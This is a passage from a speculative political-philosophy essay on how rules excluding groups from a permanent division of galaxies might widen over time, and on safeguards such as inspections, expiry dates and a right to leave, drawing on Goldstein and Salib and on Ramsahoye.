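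The 5% is invented, and the results are sensitive to it. With a 1% chance of an addition per review and no removals, the chance of at least one addition in 50 reviews falls to 39%. Some additions would be improvements. If half were, the chance of at least one mistaken addition in 50 reviews would be 72%, again with *a* at 5% and no removals.

The model is probably too optimistic in one respect, because it keeps the chances of exclusion and reversal the same after every decision. But a group that has lost its vote can't vote for its own return, so each exclusion may make reversals less likely and further exclusions easier.

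### Where the legal comparisons break down

Legislatures that met every year expanded sex-offender registers and terrorism laws. A settlement that divided the galaxies permanently might have no reviews, in which case its rule could not grow in the same way. But bargaining could make the rule too broad from the beginning, like Britain's definition of terrorism. Each party could demand the exclusion of its own enemies as a condition of signing, and small groups might have nobody in the negotiations to object.

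The penalty, losing a share of distant galaxies, may sound milder than prison, so drafters might leave out the protections that criminal courts provide, as American courts did for years with registration. But the other parties would have much more to gain from imposing it. A state has to pay to keep someone in prison, whereas excluding a group from the settlement frees its resources for everyone else. The remaining groups would therefore have an obvious incentive to find one more value system harmful.

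The parties to a permanent settlement would know they had only one chance, so they might take more care and write better rules than legislators do soon after a terrible crime. But nobody could correct the mistakes they still made.

No society has ever decided who may own a galaxy based on their values, so a panel would also have no precedents to keep it from widening the category of harm. But judges often widen a category by extending an earlier ruling slightly, and the first panel would have no rulings to extend. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

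### What drafters could choose

A rule that excluded groups only for acts, such as threats or attempted torture, would spare most supporters of retribution and wild nature. But it might let through a patient sadist, who would say nothing until he owned a galaxy too remote for anyone to interfere. To prevent this, the rule could require every group to accept inspections and a binding ban on torture before it received its share. A sadist who refused would exclude himself, and nobody would need to judge his beliefs. This would work only if inspectors could detect torture in a distant galaxy and someone could stop it.

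A closed list of acts would need some way to add cruelties that nobody has invented yet. Drafters could require a supermajority vote for any addition, which Rizzo and Whitman discuss as one way of coping with slippery slopes, but they should let a simple majority remove an addition. If removals also needed a supermajority, and this made additions and removals rarer by the same proportion, the list would grow more slowly but reach the same average length in the long run.

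Mistakes would do much less harm if the rule banned a practice without taking away a group's whole share, but real torturers would keep the means to start again in secret. Drafters could take away the whole share only from groups that repeatedly broke the ban, but by then there would already be victims.

Expiry dates would help with additions made in a panic. Suppose every addition lapsed after ten reviews unless the panel renewed it. With a 5% chance of an addition at each review, an average of 0.5 additions would be in force if the panel never renewed any, and 1 if it renewed half each time. The original ban on torture should have no expiry date, because a single missed vote could leave torture victims unprotected.

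Letting an exclusion expire would mean little if other groups had already used the excluded group's share. Someone would have to hold the share in reserve, which would also remove much of the incentive to exclude people. But the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the group might lose some of its share before its exclusion ended.

Volokh adds a reason to guarantee some rights that no panel can take away. People may oppose a sensible first step only because they fear the next one, so a firm limit on later steps makes the first one safer to support. A religious minority might refuse to sign any rule against harmful values but accept a ban on torture if the settlement guaranteed its vote and its home planet, whatever later panels thought of its theology. The guarantee would also protect some cruel groups, so it should cover the right to live somewhere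 and argue, but not the power to hurt anyone there.

Of these choices, limiting practices does most to reduce the harm from a mistake, and inspection does most to keep the rule from excluding too little. They work best together, because inspectors who found torture could stop it without first deciding whether a whole way of life deserved to survive.

### Ordinary institutions, or many separate worlds?

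Some writers doubt that the long-term future needs a special settlement. *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, argues that markets and democracy will remain the best way to govern it, even after people and AIs have settled much of space. One of its main reasons is that democracies can correct mistakes. Every policy is provisional, and voters don't need to know which policy is best as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain what to do and bad policies could last much longer.

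They are also sceptical of lock-in. One influential account assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and they point out that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious reason why groups in a free society would agree to create one, or would prefer an agreement that AI systems enforced forever to an ordinary contract or law.

This is a good argument for making any exclusion rule easy to revise. But elections correct a wrongful exclusion only if enough of the people who can still vote care about it. If those voters are doing well, they may never notice that anything is wrong.

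Goldstein and Salib discuss a new way that majorities could become dangerous. If every AI had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could win an election by creating millions of AIs that shared their opinions. They suggest several possible protections that ordinary majorities could not repeal, such as capping the AIs' share of the vote or requiring new AIs to have "basic liberal values" installed. The second requirement would itself be a test of values, and people would have to decide which values were liberal enough.

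Their picture of a settled galaxy includes a more promising idea. Planets mostly govern themselves, and belong to larger and larger federations whose rules weaken as they cover more worlds. The broadest federation might require little more than peaceful relations. A universal rule that short would be hard to stretch to disliked religions, while smaller federations could set stricter standards for their own members. But a planet could live in peace with its neighbours while torturing its own inhabitants, so even the broadest federation would need at least a ban on torture.

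Others would separate people more completely. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the best world would contain many communities, each with its own idea of a good life. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, applies this to a world with advanced AI. Ramsahoye hopes for communities strong enough to preserve their cultures, with borders open enough for people and ideas to cross. One culture may take over all the others if borders are too open and cultures too weak, but if communities close their borders completely, harmful ones can survive indefinitely and nobody can leave.

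Ramsahoye's proposal also shows how exclusion can return to a plan designed for pluralism. Even if every community were good, Ramsahoye would regard it as a lesser moral catastrophe for their variety to last forever without any process of selection, and favours "refining the set of subutopias to include only the most morally advanced". Someone would then have to decide which communities were the most advanced. This standard is much broader than a ban on torture, because a harmless but unfashionable community could fail it.

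A right to leave would prevent some of the harm that an exclusion rule is meant to prevent, with much less need to judge anyone's values. If members of a strict sect could leave whenever they liked, outsiders would have less reason to ask whether its customs were harmful. But small children and animals can't use such a right. Nor would it help people whose rulers had designed them never to want to leave, which Ramsahoye thinks AI might make possible. To protect all of these, outsiders would need to be able to enter even a closed community and stop the worst treatment, under a common rule on what they could forbid.
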